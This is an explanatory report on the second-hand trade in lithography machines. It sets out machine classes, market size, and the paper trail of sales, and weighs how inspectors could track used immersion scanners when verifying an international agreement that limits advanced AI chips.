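# Tracing used and refurbished lithography machines

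## What lithography machines are and why old ones are resold

A lithography machine prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers, the thin discs that chipmakers later cut into chips. Light shines through a mask, a plate bearing the pattern for one layer of the chip. Lenses or mirrors shrink the image, to a quarter of its size in most machines, and focus it on a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The machine then moves the wafer a little and prints the next copy. ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon and Canon in Japan dominate the business. Their machines run for decades, often long after the first owner has stopped needing them, so an ordinary second-hand trade has grown up.

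Printing is one step in a cycle that a fab (chip factory) repeats for each layer of a chip. The fab lays down a film of material, coats it, exposes it, develops the image and etches away what the image leaves unprotected. According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, a wafer can take up to six months to go through the whole process. A single chip may need as many as 100 printed patterns, according to van den Hurk (2021) in *Aligning lithography to the nanometer*. The two main types of machine that print them are steppers, which expose each field of the wafer in one flash, and scanners, which sweep the mask through the light. Raaijmakers (2021), in the trade magazine *Bits&Chips*, compared the scanner's motion to a photocopier's.

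### Wavelength and resolution

How fine a pattern a machine can print depends above all on its light. Engineers work it out with the Rayleigh criterion:

$$\text{smallest feature} = k_1 \times \frac{\text{wavelength}}{\text{numerical aperture}}$$

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics gather and focus, and k₁ is a factor that chipmakers lower by refining their optics and processes. The best machines using 193-nanometre light (a nanometre, nm, is a millionth of a millimetre) have an aperture of 1.35. Dividing 193 by 1.35 gives 143, and multiplying that by a k₁ of about 0.27 gives a resolution of 38 nm.

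The table below compares the main kinds of machine. The first four rows use figures from Nikon's current catalogue, *Lineup*. The last row uses ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, since only ASML makes machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. DUV stands for deep ultraviolet. KrF (krypton fluoride) and ArF (argon fluoride) are the gas mixtures in the lasers.

| Kind of machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature | Typical work |
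|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-line (mercury lamp) | 365 nm | 0.62 | 280 nm | Power, sensor and radio chips |
| Dry DUV, KrF | 248 nm | 0.82 | 110 nm | Mature chips; coarser layers of advanced ones |
| Dry DUV, ArF | 193 nm | 0.92 | 65 nm | Mature chips; middling layers of advanced ones |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 38 nm | Fine layers of advanced logic and memory chips |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 or 0.55 | 13 or 8 nm | The most intricate layers of the most advanced chips |

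These figures are for particular models, and some others do better. ASML's *Light & lasers* gives 220 nm as the eventual limit of its i-line machines and 80 nm for modern KrF ones. ASML also lists its i-line machines under "DUV" in its catalogue, although their 365 nm wavelength is outside the deep ultraviolet, so a sales record that gives only "DUV" may refer to a machine with quite coarse resolution.

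Immersion DUV improved on dry DUV by adding water, without changing the laser. In air, the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1. A thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer raises that limit, as ASML's *Lenses & mirrors* explains. Increasing the numerical aperture from 0.92 to 1.35 would alone have shrunk a 65 nm feature to about 44 nm. The rest of the reduction came from a lower k₁.

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing, or node, after a length, such as 28 nm, 7 nm or 3 nm. The names long ago stopped matching any dimension on the chip, so a machine that resolves 38 nm can make "7 nm" chips. *ASML EUV Dominance & China’s Semiconductor Equipment Push* (2025), from the market research firm TrendForce, assigns dry ArF machines to the 65 to 130 nm nodes, immersion DUV to 7 to 45 nm, and EUV to 16 nm and below. But no advanced fab uses only one kind of machine. Raaijmakers described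 a sequence in which EUV machines print the first layers, immersion scanners take over, and dry and older machines finish the less critical layers.

### The families on the second-hand market

ASML launched the PAS 5500 in 1991. PAS stands for Philips Automatic Stepper, after the Dutch electronics group whose researchers began the line, although many later models are scanners. ASML lists eight refurbished versions today, from the 100D, an i-line stepper, to the 1150C, an ArF scanner. All are i-line or dry DUV machines.

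TWINSCAN, the successor to the PAS 5500, appeared in 2001. It has two wafer stages, so it can measure one wafer while exposing another, and it takes 300 mm wafers, which are too large for the PAS 5500. The TWINSCAN name covers everything from i-line to EUV, so nobody can tell from an invoice for "one ASML TWINSCAN" whether the machine makes accelerometers or the fine layers of a processor. The letters and numbers after the name help identify the type. XT machines in the current catalogue are dry. NXT machines can be dry or immersion, and a final "i" marks the immersion ones, so the NXT:2000i is an immersion scanner and the NXT:1470 is dry. NXE and EXE are the EUV lines.

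Nikon's machines carry the prefix NSR. In its current range, model numbers beginning with S6 are immersion scanners, S3 dry ArF and S2 KrF. Canon's prefix is FPA, for Fine Pattern Aligner. Canon's *Creating Manufacturing Innovations for a Connected World* lists a range of i-line and KrF machines, plus one that stamps patterns onto the wafer instead of projecting them, but no 193 nm machines. The older FPA models that Canon refurbishes in the United States, from the FPA-3000 to the FPA-6000 series, are also i-line or KrF. So the used machines able to print the fine layers of advanced chips are, for practical purposes, ASML's and Nikon's, and mostly ASML's. TrendForce put ASML's share of the lithography market at about 94% in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives about 83%, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

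### Overlay and multi-patterning

A chip works only if its layers line up. Overlay measures how accurately a machine places one printed layer on top of the one beneath. When a layer is slightly misaligned, features that should meet have less area in contact. This raises resistance, so the chip runs slower and uses more energy, as Bart Paarhuis of ASML explained to Raaijmakers. Larger errors cause short circuits and broken connections.

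Overlay matters even more when a chipmaker prints one layer in several exposures, a technique called multi-patterning that produces denser patterns than the machine could print in one exposure. Suppose a layer needs parallel lines 40 nm wide with 20 nm gaps between them. An immersion scanner that resolves 38 nm can print the lines but not the gaps. The designer therefore puts the odd-numbered lines on one mask and the even-numbered lines on another. Each mask then has 40 nm lines separated by 80 nm gaps, which the scanner can easily print. The fab exposes and etches the first set, coats the wafer again, and prints the second set down the middle of the gaps, leaving 20 nm of clear space on either side of each line.

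If the second exposure lands 5 nm too far to the right, the gaps between the lines are alternately 25 nm and 15 nm wide. If it lands 20 nm off, the lines touch and the circuit shorts. In a single exposure, the same error would move all the lines together and leave the gaps unchanged.

Real layouts are less tidy than this, but they follow the principle in Siemens' *Introduction to multi-patterning*, which is to divide the shapes between masks until each shape has enough room around it to print. For machine builders, this means that the combined overlay of all the exposures in a layer has to be at least as good as that of a single exposure, as Donis Flagello of Nikon told Dorsch in the 2015 article *Changes and Challenges Abound in Multi-patterning Lithography*. In the same article, Gary Zhang of ASML said that a typical metal layer needed one exposure at the 28 nm node, two at 14 nm and three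 at 10 nm.

An older immersion scanner can print lines as fine as a new one, but it works more slowly and spoils more chips when a layer needs several exposures, which affects what it is worth. The resolution of immersion scanners has barely changed in years. The NSR-S630D, a discontinued model in Nikon's *Products archive*, has the same 38 nm resolution as Nikon's newest, but overlay has improved a great deal across the industry's machines. According to Raaijmakers, the overlay error on ASML's immersion scanners fell from 3 nm on the NXT:1950i of 2010 to 1.4 nm on the NXT:2000i and 1 nm on the NXT:2050i, while output rose from 175 to 295 wafers an hour. In the example above, 3 nm is 15% of the gap and 1 nm is 5%.

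According to Tom's Hardware, DUV multi-patterning can nevertheless reach the 7 nm node and even 5 nm, but a 7 nm chip can take up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine using EUV. SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, has made 7 nm processors for Huawei this way, though production takes much longer than it would with EUV. TrendForce judges that below 7 nm, the cost and the share of failed chips become increasingly hard to sustain.

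### Why machines outlive their first owner

About 95% of all PAS 5500 machines, roughly 1,800, were still in use in 2023, according to *Revitalization through refurbishment*, an article for ASML (Powers, 2023). This implies that ASML had built about 1,900 and that only about 100 had gone out of service in the line's 32 years. The figure is ASML's own, and the company may define "in use" generously. Ted Shafer, who manages ASML's sales of older machines, gave a similar figure of more than 90% in *Three decades of PAS 5500* (Hofman, 2021), but he included machines that survive only as the core of a rebuilt one. Since 2009, ASML has made every "new" PAS 5500 this way, by buying an old core and building on it.

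Shafer also described the history of one machine, a PAS 5500/200 that ASML sold to the American memory maker Micron around 1996. Micron used such machines for the finest layers of its chips and moved them to coarser layers as better ones arrived. The industry began switching from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers in 2000, and Micron sold its 200 mm equipment over the next few years. Shafer, by then at an investment bank that resold chipmaking equipment for clients, found a second owner for the machine, which was used to make radio parts for some years. Later ASML refurbished it, improved its resolution from 350 nm to 280 nm, renamed it a PAS 5500/275 and sold it to a company making chips for virtual reality. By Shafer's account this was not unusual, but anyone tracing the machine would have to follow it through three owners and a change of model number in 25 years.

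Hofman estimates that leading chipmakers typically keep a new machine for 10 to 15 years, moving it to less demanding work in stages before selling it. When a chipmaker moves to larger wafers or needs to print finer patterns, its old machine can still be useful to others, so selling it recovers money that scrapping would not.

The buyers mostly make chips that gain little from smaller features. These include power chips, which switch and regulate electric current; analogue and sensor chips, which turn light, pressure or motion into signals; and radio chips, which send and receive signals. ASML estimates that about two thirds of the components in a device such as a new smartphone are made on machines of the PAS 5500 class. Price is an obvious attraction, but Powers gives other reasons to buy an older machine. It may be the only one that fits a fab's limits on weight or height, or that handles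 small wafers or materials other than silicon. Demand is steady enough that Nikon now offers a newly built i-line stepper, which Nikon's *NSR-2205iL1 5x Reduction i-line Stepper* describes as a supplement to or replacement for existing ones. The new stepper's resolution is 350 nm, the same as that of Micron's 1990s machine.

Manufacturers support old machines for as long as there is demand for them. ASML has been redesigning obsolete electronics for the PAS 5500 so that it can keep these machines running until at least 2035. All three original makers sell refurbished machines, as do independent dealers.

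Most of this trade involves machines too coarse to matter for AI chips, but finer machines are entering it. ASML's refurbished range now extends to early TWINSCAN XT and NXT machines. The NXT line began in 2010 with an immersion scanner, and if its first buyers follow the usual pattern of reselling after 10 to 15 years, they have been selling since about 2020.

### The verification problem

An international agreement to limit advanced AI chips would depend on knowing where anyone can make such chips. New lithography machines are easier to track than used ones, because few companies build them and only one builds EUV machines. A government evading the agreement could equip an undeclared fab, meaning a chip factory it had not reported as required, with immersion scanners from chipmakers that no longer wanted them. Inspectors checking the original maker's order book would find no sign of this,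 because the maker would have sold nothing new. The fab would also need a lot of other equipment, and enough scanners for the extra exposures that multi-patterning requires. High costs and poor yields would deter the government less than a commercial chipmaker, because its fab would not have to make a profit. Most used machines would still go to buyers such as sensor and power-chip companies purchasing what they can afford, and inspectors would have to pick out the few exceptions.

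## Deciding which used machines need to be tracked

ASML alone has more than 6,000 lithography machines in the field, including more than 1,300 immersion scanners, according to *DUV 產品和商業機會* (Boom, 2024), a Chinese translation of an ASML investor presentation. That is too many for inspectors to follow with equal care. Which ones deserve attention depends on what each can contribute to making advanced chips and how many a hidden fab would need.

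### Four classes by capability

The wavelength of a machine's light, and whether it uses water between the lens and the wafer, separate used machines into three groups: i-line and 248 nm machines, dry 193 nm machines, and immersion machines. Resolution has barely changed across immersion machines, so they need to be divided further by speed and overlay, which is how accurately a machine aligns each layer of a chip with the one below.

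Makers quote overlay in two ways. Single-machine overlay applies when the same machine prints both layers. Matched overlay applies when the wafer moves to another machine between layers, which adds error. The table gives figures for typical ASML machines.

| Class | Example | Resolution | Single-machine overlay | Matched overlay | Wafers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-line and 248 nm | XT:400L (i-line) | 220–350 nm | 20 nm | – | 230 |
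| i-line and 248 nm | XT:860M (248 nm) | about 110 nm | 12 nm | – | 240 |
| Dry 193 nm | XT:1450 | 57 nm | – | – | 143 |
| Older immersion | XT:1900i | 36.5 nm | 4.6 nm | – | 131 |
| Older immersion | XT:1950Hi | 38 nm | 4 nm | 7 nm | 148 |
| Older immersion | NXT:1950i | 38 nm | under 3 nm | – | 175 |
| Recent immersion | NXT:1980Di | 38 nm | 1.6 nm | 2.5 nm | 275 |
| Recent immersion | NXT:1980Fi | 38 nm | – | 2.5 nm | 330 |
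| Recent immersion | NXT:2100i | 38 nm | 0.9 nm | 1.3 nm | 295 |

The coarsest class covers a wide range of performance. Nikon's first 248 nm machine, the NSR-1505EX of 1988, began with a resolution of 500 nm and later reached 250 nm with an overlay of 100 nm, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*. The XT:860M performs far better, though its resolution in the table is an estimate based on the numerical aperture of 0.80 given in ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:860M DUV lithography machine*. The i-line XT:400L can switch between 200 mm and 300 mm wafers in under a week, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:400L DUV lithography system*, so it could serve either an old fab or an advanced one.

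ASML (2006) aimed the dry XT:1450 at volume production just below 60 nm and suggested that customers could also use it to develop 32 nm processes with double patterning. The earlier XT:1400 was also dry, but ASML (2004) planned a kit to convert it to immersion on the fab floor, so it is harder to class as strictly dry.

The first of the older immersion machines for volume production is the XT:1700i, which ASML (2005) announced for the 45 nm node with an aperture of 1.2. The XT:1900i raised the aperture to 1.35, and the slightly later XT:1950i was faster (ASML, 2008). The table's figures for the XT:1950Hi, a variant, come from a dealer's advertisement, Bridgetronic's *ASML Twinscan XT 1950 Hi Scanner*, which was still current in September 2025. The NXT:1950i is the borderline case. ASML described its overlay and speed as necessary for cost-efficient double patterning. By mid-2011 chipmakers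 were using more than 80 of them to make devices at 45 to 32 nm, and ASML (2011) was offering extensions to reach 22 nm.

ASML's overlay requirements are a reasonable threshold for the "recent" class. Shilov (2018), in *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV*, reported that for a 7 nm process ASML allowed a total error of 3.5 nm on the finished product, of which the scanner could contribute 2.5 nm. For a 5 nm process the limits were 2.4 nm and 1.9 nm. The NXT:1980 machines meet the requirement for 7 nm even when wafers move between machines. De Graaf, Weichselbaum and colleagues (2016), in *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes*, presented the 1980Di as suitable for both nodes.

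These requirements are for commercial production, though, and a machine that falls short of them may still make some working chips. A small fab with few machines can also send each wafer back to the machine that printed the previous layer, which would give an XT:1950Hi an overlay of 4 nm instead of 7 nm. Older immersion machines therefore remain a concern.

### Whether dry machines could print the finest layers

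SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, argued in early 2023 that a ban on immersion scanners alone would leave a gap because of self-aligned quadruple patterning. In this technique, the fab prints widely spaced lines, deposits a film on their sides and removes the originals, which leaves two thin lines for each printed one. Repeating these steps leaves four, so the scanner has to print only a quarter as densely as the final pattern.

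TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, spaces the finest wires of its 7 nm process 40 nm apart, measured from the start of one wire to the start of the next. With quadruple patterning the printed spacing is 160 nm, so each printed line is 80 nm wide. Rearranging the Rayleigh criterion for a dry 193 nm machine with an aperture of 0.93 gives

$$k_1 = \frac{80 \times 0.93}{193} \approx 0.385$$

The physical limit for k₁ is 0.25, so a dry machine could print these lines. SemiAnalysis used the same method to find that good 248 nm machines could print the 64 nm spacing of 14 and 16 nm processes, with a k₁ of 0.41 to 0.48. Applying its method to the 40 nm spacing gives the best 248 nm machine a k₁ of 0.30, which is difficult but physically possible.

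However, this arithmetic covers only parallel lines. A circuit also needs cuts through the lines and holes to connect one layer to the next. *EUV lithography weighing the options for future logic and memory applications*, from the Belgian research centre imec, describes quadruple patterning as a single lithography step for the lines, followed by deposition and etching, with separate "block" layers to interrupt them. In Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices*, Harry Levinson of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries said the hard part of doing this optically was the number and placement of cuts and, above all, the contact holes. A dry machine would have to split these shapes among more masks than an immersion machine, and place each one accurately.

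Overlay error practically rules out 248 nm machines for this work. The XT:860M's error is 12 nm, more than half the width of a 20 nm wire. SemiAnalysis advised regulators to consider overlay as well as resolution. A government willing to pay heavily could in theory use dry 193 nm machines, but SemiAnalysis's examples of 7 nm production without EUV, at TSMC and SMIC, both used immersion.

### How many machines a small hidden fab needs

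Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, supplied the main figures for an estimate in April 2026. They based them on the NXT:1980 family, which prints 275 to 330 wafers an hour. A machine printing 275 wafers an hour for all 8,760 hours of a year would make about 2.4 million passes, each exposing a whole wafer once. They estimated that a modern 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, with about a dozen critical layers needing two to four exposures each.

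Those critical layers need 24 to 48 passes a wafer. Suppose a hidden fab starts 10,000 wafers a month and its immersion machines achieve 60% of the theoretical ceiling. Then it needs

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 12 \times (24\ \text{to}\ 48)}{0.6 \times 2.4\ \text{million}} \approx 2\ \text{to}\ 4\ \text{immersion machines}$$

The 60% figure is an assumption, but it is reasonable for a well-run fab. Boom reports stable production of 5,000 wafers a day on ASML's high-end immersion machines, about 70% of the ceiling at 295 wafers an hour. ASML (2010) announced that more than 25 immersion machines had each processed over a million wafers within 365 days. That was at least 65% of the ceiling for any model then on sale, but these were the best performers. A hidden fab would probably do worse, since the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides. At 40%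 of the ceiling, the fab would need three to six machines.

The number of passes is also a rough estimate. Quadruple patterning may take one exposure for the lines and several for the cuts, so the number of exposures in a layer doesn't necessarily match the factor by which the pattern is multiplied. But ASML's count of 34 steps for an immersion-only 7 nm process is in the middle of the range and works out to three machines.

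Ten thousand wafers a month would be a small output for a commercial chipmaker, but it would be enough to make many AI chips. An NXT:1980Di can expose a field of up to 26 by 33 mm, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, and roughly 60 chips of that size fit on a wafer. If only 20% worked, the lowest yield that the American Enterprise Institute quotes for SMIC's 5 nm process, the fab would still produce 1.4 million good chips a year, compared with Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million. One NXT:1980Di could support 2,500 to 5,000 wafers a month, or about 360,000 to 720,000 good chips a year on the same assumptions. A fab that depended on one immersion machine would have to stop production whenever that machine was down, but a patient government might accept that.

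Changing the assumptions moves the estimate, mostly upwards:

| Change from the first calculation | Immersion machines |
|---|---|
| None | 2–4 |
| Machines reach only 40% of their ceiling | 3–6 |
| NXT:1950i machines, 175 wafers an hour | 3–6 |
| XT:1900i machines, 131 wafers an hour | 4–8 |
| 20 further layers on immersion, one exposure each | 4–6 |
| All the other layers on immersion, one exposure each | 8–10 |
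| 25,000 wafers a month, to offset a yield of 20% instead of 50% | 5–10 |

The number of machines needed to make a given number of working chips depends heavily on yield, although the number needed to process a given number of wafers does not. Lower yield adds to the disadvantage of older machines, because their poorer overlay spoils more chips. If a fab using XT:1900i machines started two and a half times as many wafers, it would need about 10 to 21 machines, and that purchase would be much harder to hide.

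If 12 of the 80 layers are critical, the other 68 need about 8.2 million passes a year at one exposure each. That would take about 7 machines as fast as the XT:860M, or 11 as slow as the XT:1450, running at 60% of their maximum throughput. The whole fab would then have 9 to 15 lithography machines. If the figure of 80 already includes repeated exposures, 3 to 9 dry machines would be enough for the remaining 32 to 56 passes per wafer.

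SemiAnalysis arrived at a similar ratio in a different context. It estimated that SMIC's more than 100 existing DUV machines could support well over 100,000 wafers a month of 7 nm production, or about one machine for every 1,000 wafers a month.

The dry machines would have to take 300 mm wafers like the immersion scanners beside them, which rules out the PAS 5500s that make up much of the second-hand trade. Many TWINSCAN and Nikon machines would still be suitable, and these have many legitimate buyers. One missing dry scanner would mean little, but a buyer who collected a dozen with no obvious fab to put them in would be worth questioning. Dry machines could also matter as a source of parts.

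An inventory of immersion machines can miss far fewer. The two to four needed for a fab of this size are only 0.15% to 0.3% of ASML's 1,300, so an inventory that lost track of 1%, or 13 machines, could miss enough to equip three to six such fabs. The open market can also supply enough machines to matter. In June 2026, the online marketplace Moov had nine used immersion scanners of one model for sale, according to its *TWINSCAN XT:1700Fi* page. Based on speed alone, those nine could just about process 10,000 wafers a month at 48 passes per wafer, though their smaller aperture would make 7 nm work harder than on later models.

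### Three ways to set the line

A list of named models is the easiest rule to apply, because a broker or customs officer can check the machine's type plate. The Dutch government in effect used such a list when it revoked ASML's licence to ship the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i to China, as Shilov reported in *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China*. By Boom's count, a list confined to high-end immersion models would have covered well over 100 machines in late 2024. But it would have missed the NXT:1980 family, which the calculation above covers, and all the older immersion scanners.

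A longer list would solve that problem but would not account for upgrades. ASML (2015) said it could upgrade every NXT:1970Ci in the field to the performance of an NXT:1980Di. Boom shows a series of field upgrades beginning with the NXT:1950i. A machine may therefore be more capable than the name on its plate suggests, and a list that covered only models above the NXT:1950i would give buyers a reason to buy an NXT:1950i and upgrade it afterwards.

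The American Enterprise Institute proposal would instead set export controls by measurable properties: wavelength, aperture, overlay and whether the machine uses immersion. In principle, this would cover an upgraded machine whatever it is called. Wavelength, aperture and immersion are fairly easy to establish from the hardware, but overlay is much harder because it depends on the test.

For the NXT:1980Di, ASML's launch announcement gives an overlay of 1.2 nm for a single machine and about 2 nm for matched machines, while its product page gives limits of 1.6 and 2.5 nm. If a treaty used the 1.9 nm overlay requirement for the 5 nm node as its threshold, the same model would pass or fail depending on which figure the inspector used. ASML's *Refurbished systems* describes restoring used TWINSCAN machines to an agreed performance baseline, so two refurbished machines with the same model name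 could have different capabilities.

Inspectors could measure overlay themselves only on an installed, working machine, not on one crated for shipment to a buyer. An owner might also deliberately set a machine up badly before the test. Inspectors would have to test all 1,300 immersion machines to decide which ones to track, then retest them after upgrades. A performance threshold would therefore cost more than tracking every immersion machine, and would still leave out older scanners that a hidden fab could use.

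Tracking every machine would avoid arguments over which ones to include. It would cover dry machines that a government might push to their limits, and it would make bulk purchases visible. It would also more than quadruple the number of ASML machines to follow, not counting Nikon's and Canon's. Checking each ASML machine once a year would mean about 115 checks a week, compared with 25 for immersion machines alone, although many are in the same fabs and one visit could cover dozens. Much of the extra effort would go to tracking machines that make sensors and power chips.

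The most practical rule would be to track every 193 nm immersion machine individually, regardless of age, model or measured overlay. A model list that includes Nikon's machines would help inspectors recognise them, though inspectors would need to add any dry machine that had been converted to immersion. For dry 300 mm machines, yearly totals from each owner and reports of bulk sales would probably be enough. This rule would cover more machines than one based on 7 nm overlay, but the older immersion scanners are useful enough to justify tracking, and there are so few that including them would add little work. These limits are for verification and need not match the legal thresholds for export licences.

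The number of immersion machines to track would keep growing. ASML shipped 129 new ones in 2024 and 131 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Its own resales would add little to the workload. ASML's *Q3 2024 financial results* (2024) list sales of 11 used machines of all types in the second quarter of that year and 10 in the third. Brokers and chipmakers also sell used machines, but most of the work would be confirming that machines nobody had reported as sold were still in place.

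## Following a sale through refurbishers, brokers and auctions

ASML publishes the number of used machines it sells each quarter, and Nikon gives a yearly figure. Nobody publishes a figure for the chipmakers, brokers, banks and auctioneers who sell the rest. An investigator tracing one of those machines has to rely on each seller's records, and some sellers know far more than others about what they are selling.

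### Who sells used machines, and what they know

The original makers know the most, since they built the machines and often serviced them. ASML buys machines back from customers and refurbishes about 30 in a typical year, at sites in the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States, according to Powers. Between 20 and 25 of those are PAS machines, which leaves five to ten a year that could be TWINSCANs. ASML (2026) reported selling 38 used machines in 2024 and 27 in 2025, compared with 380 and 300 new ones, and ASML (2026) reported selling another 17 used machines in the first half of 2026. These totals don't separate immersion scanners from old i-line steppers.

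By 2021 ASML had refurbished and resold well over 500 PAS 5500s. It may also change a machine's model number before reselling it, as it did with Micron's old stepper, or convert it to another wavelength, according to Hofman. A search under the old model name would not find a converted machine, and probably only ASML's files link the two names.

Nikon has been buying back and reselling machines since 2000. Nikon's *Reusing semiconductor lithography systems to reduce waste* puts the total at 449 by March 2023, or about 20 a year, but the business has since shrunk. Subtracting new machines from the combined totals in Nikon (2026) gives 18 refurbished machines in the year to March 2023, then 15, 10 and 5 in the following years, with 6 forecast for the year to March 2027. Nikon's sales figures by wavelength combine new and refurbished machines. They show no immersion machines sold in the year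 to March 2026, so none of that year's five refurbished machines were immersion models. Some of the 11 immersion machines sold two years earlier could have been refurbished.

Nikon also takes part in sales that other companies make. Nikon Precision's *Refurbished Equipment* sets out the options for customers in the United States and Europe. Nikon will refurbish a machine with its own parts, install it and guarantee its performance, or install one with a more limited guarantee. If a buyer has found a machine elsewhere, Nikon will inspect it before the purchase and install it afterwards. Nikon then learns who the new owner is without making the sale, but only if the buyer hires it.

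Canon's American subsidiary sells refurbished machines that it obtains through Canon offices worldwide. Canon says it also refurbishes machines for companies that already own them. This work can change the wafer size a machine takes without any sale, so a description from the last sale may be out of date by the next. Canon gives no sales figures in its account of the programme, but this matters little for advanced chips because the machines are all i-line or 248 nm.

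A chipmaker selling its own surplus knows a machine's recent history best, because its engineers ran the machine and kept the maintenance records. The German chipmaker Infineon sells old equipment through its website. One entry in its *Wafer Fabrication Equipment* catalogue, for a machine that implants ions in wafers, reproduces what looks like an internal questionnaire. The questions cover the maker's serial number, missing parts, upgrades, serious failures in the past three years, the quality of the crating, and whether Infineon bought the machine new or second-hand. The answers include a serial number, an earlier location in Singapore, and a present location on level 3 of a fab in Kulim, Malaysia. The entry for an ASML scanner in the same catalogue has almost none of this information.

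Online marketplaces get most of their information from sellers. Moov, the largest by its own account, had more than $4 billion of equipment on offer when its chief executive, Steven Zhou, spoke to Lin for *US second-hand semiconductor equipment platform Moov vying for lucrative market*. Zhou said that Moov verifies its listings and certifies buyers to make sure that the end user and end use comply with trade restrictions. If the process works as he described, Moov has the names of many end users that its public pages don't show. But Moov's refund guarantee also covers brokers, and a broker buying for stock may not yet have an end user to name. Machines returned under the guarantee go back into Moov's inventory, so a recorded sale is not always final.

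Dealers buy machines and resell them, sometimes to one another. SurplusGLOBAL of South Korea is one of the largest platforms for used equipment, according to 3D InCites. Its executives discussed the Korean trade with von Trapp in *A Conversation with Bruce Kim and Jin Choi*. A dealer's books should show who supplied a machine and who bought it, but those may be only two of many owners. Tal Levin of Green Technology Investments, an Arizona firm, said in a Moov announcement that his company looks on Moov first when it wants to buy a machine.

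Leasing firms and banks enter the trade because they finance equipment. A lessor owns the machine throughout the lease, so it has good reason to know where the machine is. Macquarie, an Australian financial group, sells from its own inventory, buys equipment outright and helps chipmakers dispose of their surplus. Macquarie's *Canon FPA-3000 i5++*, a listing for an i-line stepper, gives an asset number, a build date and a location in Austin, Texas, but Macquarie does not warrant that this information is complete or accurate.

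A liquidator winding up a bankrupt chipmaker may know the least about its machines of any seller, because the engineers have left and may have taken their records with them. Auction houses, in China and elsewhere, sell for liquidators and for solvent companies that need to clear a building by a certain date. They register bidders, so they can identify the winner, though the winner may well be a dealer.

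### How large the market is

The most quoted estimate puts worldwide sales of used chipmaking equipment of every kind at $10 billion a year or more. It appears in *The Potential Role of the Secondary Market for Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Namdar and Saénz, 2024), an MIT study sponsored by the US government, which adds that sales could approach $50 billion a year before long. The study cites a 2022 *Fast Company* article by "Zhou, S.", who has a vested interest in the estimate, for both figures. The article argued that the second-hand market could relieve the chip shortage.

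The author is almost certainly Moov's Steven Zhou. He made a similar case in the trade press in *A Burgeoning Secondary SME Market is Inevitable*, which he signed as the company's chief executive. Moov makes its money from used equipment, and a market that looks large and neglected helps it win customers and investors. Namdar and Saénz discuss Moov in the same paragraph as the estimate but don't mention the connection.

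The $50 billion figure may also confuse the value of unused equipment with yearly sales. In a profile on one of its websites, Moov quotes Zhou as estimating that idle and surplus chipmaking equipment has a fair market value of about $50 billion. Owners might sell that equipment over many years or never, so if the MIT figure has the same origin, it doesn't measure yearly sales.

The $10 billion figure is more believable. Namdar and Saénz also report that used equipment sales have historically been about 5 to 10% of new equipment sales. New sales passed $100 billion in 2021, which would put used sales at $5 billion to $10 billion. Moov's *Secondary Semiconductor Equipment Market Trends 2022* applied the same percentages to forecast new sales of $117.5 billion for 2022 and got $5.9 billion to $11.8 billion. "At least" $10 billion is therefore near the top of the usual range.

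Moov then argued that the range was too low. It asked 80 people at chipmakers what share of their equipment budget went on used machines, and multiplied the answers by the whole industry's spending. The result was $12.4 billion to $28.2 billion, which Moov (2023) publicised as possibly more than twice the usual estimate. The multiplication is weak because a few giant chipmakers account for much of the industry's spending, and one executive told Namdar and Saénz that companies such as TSMC and Texas Instruments typically do not buy used equipment for production. Applying small firms' habits to TSMC's budget would greatly inflate the total, and Moov describes no adjustment for company size.

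There appears to be no public figure for used lithography sales alone, but a crude estimate is possible. Namdar and Saénz list the market value of each kind of new machine, and immersion, dry 193 nm, 248 nm and i-line machines add up to about $8.2 billion. If used sales are 5 to 10% of that, they would be worth roughly $400 million to $800 million a year. But nobody has shown that this rule of thumb holds for lithography, and the study gives no year for its figures, so the estimate is good for little more than the order of magnitude.

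For tracing, the number of machines matters more than their price. ASML and Nikon together sold 48 used machines in 2024 and 32 in 2025, counting Nikon's fiscal years, which end in March, towards the previous calendar year. Other sellers could account for many more. A leading chipmaker might keep a new machine for about 15 years. If each of the more than 6,000 ASML machines in the field changed hands that often, there would be about 400 sales a year. If each changed hands every 30 years, there would be about 200. At the same rates, ASML's 1,300 immersion scanners would account for between 43 and 87 sales a year. The present number is probably lower because many of those scanners are too new for their first owners to want to sell them, but it will rise as they age.

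Nobody has measured the trade properly. Moov says this is because brokers and other middlemen have done six-figure deals with pen and paper, and most equipment makers include resale revenue in a broader category. Lithography is better documented than most kinds of equipment, since two of its three makers at least count machines. Moov's own sales give some indication of how much of the trade involves advanced fabs. Equipment for 300 mm wafers, the size that leading chipmakers use, accounts for 22% of spending on its marketplace, compared with 47% for 200 mm equipment and 21% for 150 mm equipment.

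### The steps of a sale and the papers they leave

Selling a lithography machine should leave a long paper trail, but nobody holds all of it. The table lists the documents that sales of such heavy equipment normally produce. The contracts are private, so the serial number column is based on a judgement about usual practice.

| Step | Main document | Who holds it | Maker's serial number | How it can fail |
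|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | Web page or broker's data sheet | Seller, marketplace | Rarely | Old, copied or generic text |
| Inspection | Report and photographs | Buyer, inspector | Usually | Skipped, or done without power |
| Contract | Sales agreement, invoice | The two parties | Often | Covers one link in a chain |
| De-installation | Service report, parts checklist | Seller, contractor | Usually | Parts removed or swapped later |
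| Crating | Packing list | Contractor, shipper | Sometimes | Only crate numbers and weights |
| Freight and customs | Waybill or bill of lading; customs declaration | Carrier, customs | Seldom | Vague contents; a middleman as recipient |
| Refurbishment | Work order, record of parts | Refurbisher | Usually | New model name; parts from several machines |
| Installation | Service report, software licence | Installer, new owner | Usually | An independent installer tells nobody |
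| Acceptance | Signed test results | New owner, installer | Usually | No test in an "as is" sale |

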